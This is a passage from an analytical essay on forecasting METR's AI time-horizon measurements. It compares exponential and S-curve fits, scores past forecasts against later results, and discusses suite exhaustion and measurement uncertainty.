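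The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which are roughly proportional errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difference. When errors are measured in minutes, the early models have little effect on the fit. An approximate reconstruction of the S-curve from METR's horizons and the inflection date gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. This 16-fold miss adds only about 2 to the mean squared error.

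Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They suggested that a model's ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. If each follows its own S-curve, their product can look exponential while one takes over from the other, then flatten when the second levels off. In Ge and colleagues' two-part version, the base model's inflection point came in November 2024 and reasoning's would come on 6 June 2026. Exponential growth would then last only if new breakthroughs kept arriving. Berthelot and colleagues described Olympic records in a similar way, as a series of curves that each level off.

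METR responds to the general argument on its page, calling a logistic trend a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can give very different estimates of the limit. The marathon curves had the same weakness. Ge and colleagues agreed that the data alone could not rule out either view, and said their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast.

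### Scoring both curves

The reconstructed S-curve levels off at about three and a half hours. Seven weeks before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, METR had published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, but the interval for that estimate, 1.8 to 21 hours, included the curve's limit. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6. Its horizon is now estimated at about 12 hours, and the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the limit.

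Every forecast in the next table starts from the data that Ge and colleagues used, which ended in November 2025. The two exponential forecasts start from the record that month, 2.9 hours, and use the doubling times METR had published by then.

| Forecast | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 h | 2.9 h |
| S-curve (reconstructed) | 3.1 h | 3.5 h |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.7 h | 9.5 h |
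| Doubling every 4 months | 4.5 h | 23 h |
| METR's estimate | 12 h | 27 h |

The S-curve did little better than the no-change baseline, and after a year the measured horizon was almost eight times its forecast. The measured horizon was nearly three times the long-run exponential's forecast, and the faster exponential's forecast was about 15% too low. The change of suite accounts for part of these errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR moved it to the enlarged suite, and a similar rise would lift the S-curve's limit to about five and a half hours, still far below 27 hours.

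The two-part version is harder to test. Once the base model has levelled off, the horizon could at most about double after June 2026, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would nearly triple it by late November. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, and measurements that imprecise cannot distinguish a doubling from a tripling. METR's November results show continued growth, but this is only mild evidence against the two-part version.

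Forecasters who expected exponential growth have missed in both directions. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the record that month was GPT-5's 2.3 hours. In January 2026 Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Extending the long-run trend would have given somewhat less than 20. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast. A model with that horizon would succeed on a 24-hour task only slightly more than half the time, so the March revision seems to have gone too far, at least on METR's new tasks.

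### How even the scale is

A horizon can also grow quickly because, over some ranges, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons with a model that lets a task's difficulty for AI follow any rising curve as the time a person needs for it increases. They found the curve almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

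On the enlarged suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch between those dates. Some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The growth since February 2025 can't, because every record since then lies above the stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

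Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

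The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. Such an error still affects forecasts: at 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for reaching any given horizon by about four months. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR's strongest testers had worked on the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

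The trend may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report internally with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the estimated horizons between June and October. Benchmark horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially on checkable tasks while progress on messier work is slower.

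### When the long tasks run out

The record series could go flat because agents have stopped improving or because the suite is exhausted, so a forecaster needs to look at the success rate on the longest tasks. New models would keep failing the same long tasks in the first case and would pass nearly all of them in the second. An exhausted suite would also put the 50% point beyond the longest task, where there are no results to estimate it from.

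A simplified calculation shows why the estimates become unstable. Suppose a suite has 31 long tasks of 12 hours each, the agent tries each task once, and β is 1.

| Success on the 12-hour tasks | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 6–25 h |
| 75% | 36 h | 18–110 h |
| 90% | 108 h | 46 h to no upper limit |

METR's real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but those say little about a model that passes almost all of them.

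In early 2026, METR's suite became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably, though the models were still improving. Cotra reported that, of its 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR judged it roughly on trend.

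METR also publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, so its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without one. Anyone who fitted a curve to the public series that summer would have seen no new record after May and might have read the gap as a plateau.

By autumn METR was relying on other evidence. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. The November suite then added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people on one of the open-ended tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

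Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for models already measured. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster should therefore treat a new suite as a regime break and, where possible, compare models that METR has measured on both suites.

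### Dating the marks

No method in earlier sections can estimate a limit for this series. Fitting a curve that levels off requires data from the part where growth slows, and the horizons have shown no lasting slowdown. Extreme value theory would need results from many independent systems near the top, and METR had measured only 33 models on the original suite.

The 1/*n* rule doesn't fit either. METR counts 17 of those 33 models as state of the art, whereas 33 draws from a fixed distribution would produce about four records. METR chooses notable models to test, which raises the count, but not enough to explain the gap.

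Power-law decay does not fit because the improvements are not shrinking. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, successive records on the original suite multiplied the horizon by 1.7, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.7, and on the enlarged suite Opus 4.6 multiplied it by about 2.2. The record index is also a poor guide because it depends on company release schedules. Two of these records came five days apart in November 2025. If either company had skipped its release, the series would have one fewer record but almost the same growth over time.

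The model that suits the series best starts from the current record and assumes a constant monthly growth rate. It forecasts when a mark will be reached but gives no upper limit. A forecaster could also have used it to predict when models would exhaust METR's enlarged suite. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on that suite, and 16 hours is about 1.6 doublings higher. At the 89 days per doubling that METR reported in January, the record would reach 16 hours in mid-April 2026, and at 131 days per doubling, in late June. METR posted its notice on 8 May. The forecaster would have had to guess the 16-hour threshold, though, because METR announced it only when a model had reached it.

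Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon in the same model reaches one working month, or 167 hours, in early September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and around the start of June 2028 if it doubles every seven. Confirming either date would require tasks of that length. Two human attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, about five times as many as for 32-hour tasks, and the total doubles with each doubling of the horizon.
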